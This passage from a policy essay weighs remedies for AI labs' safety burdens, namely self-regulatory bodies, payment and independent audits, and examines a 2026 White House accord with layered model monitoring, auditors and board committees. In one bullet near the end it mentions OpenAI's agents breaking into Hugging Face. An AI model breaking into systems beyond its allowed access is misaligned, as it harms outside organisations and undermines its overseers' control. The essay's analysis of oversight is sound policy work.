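Some AI companies prefer a body of their own. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standards and audits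 instead of a regulator under White House control. But independence from the White House would not be enough if the companies chose the body's staff and wrote its definitions, because they would still decide what counts as dangerous.

**Payment for those who bear the burden.** In principle, payment is the most direct remedy for a burden shift, but the cases contain very little evidence about it. Szilard proposed a fund for young physicists who withheld their results, and an Arizona court made a developer compensate a cattle feedlot, but neither shows how a research field would behave if it had to pay its neighbours regularly. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security groups is voluntary, and the company decides the amount. Payment would also require someone to estimate the burden, which would help fill in several of the unknown entries in the table.

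**Independent audit.** Responsible Care's early record is a good argument against relying on unaudited promises, but there is less evidence that audits solve the problem. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors also need somebody to act on a bad report. If the audited company pays for the audit, neighbouring fields don't have to, but the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. That conflict would be smaller if all the companies paid into a shared fund and someone outside the companies chose the auditors.

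Seats with real power have the best historical support of the four remedies. Audits seem worth having but are unlikely to do much without penalties. Payment is worth trying because so little is known about it.

### The White House accord as a live test

The accord gives researchers a chance to check these predictions against events that have not happened yet. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

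1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and stop them from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer is broader than many of the companies' earlier rules because it includes training. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and acknowledged that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

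The companies set dates at a meeting with the task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each must form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the last layer, the board committee, is softer. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the same day. Musk signed the accord for xAI, but the December statement lists SpaceX.

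Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that all of this remains voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord doesn't define a qualified auditor, independence or a conflict of interest. Desai's firm sells this kind of audit and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real and not new. When seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023, some of which involved outside oversight, Fortune (2023) noted that nobody had specified who would do the auditing.

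The order of the deadlines is also a problem. The companies must hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so they will choose the auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check. An auditor hired that early might be asked to help write the standards, and would then be judging its own work.

Meeting the December deadline will show little, because hiring a firm is easy. Four later developments would be more informative:

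- **The scope of the audits.** If auditors examine training and internal use as closely as public release, that would count against the first and third predictions. An audit limited to released products would leave out the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **What the minimum standards rule out.** Each company should be able to name something it was doing in December that the standards made it change. If all six already comply on 31 January, they have probably drawn the line just beyond their current work.
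- **The response to the first bad report.** A company could change the experiment, or it could change the standard. A looser standard with no new evidence about risk would support the second prediction. An outsider can tell the difference only if the company publishes both the finding and the old wording.
- **Costs outside the companies.** The accord requires companies to fix the problems their auditors find, but has no provision for paying a company like Hugging Face or the maintainers of a program like curl. If a company's safety plan relies on their work, its budget should include money for it.
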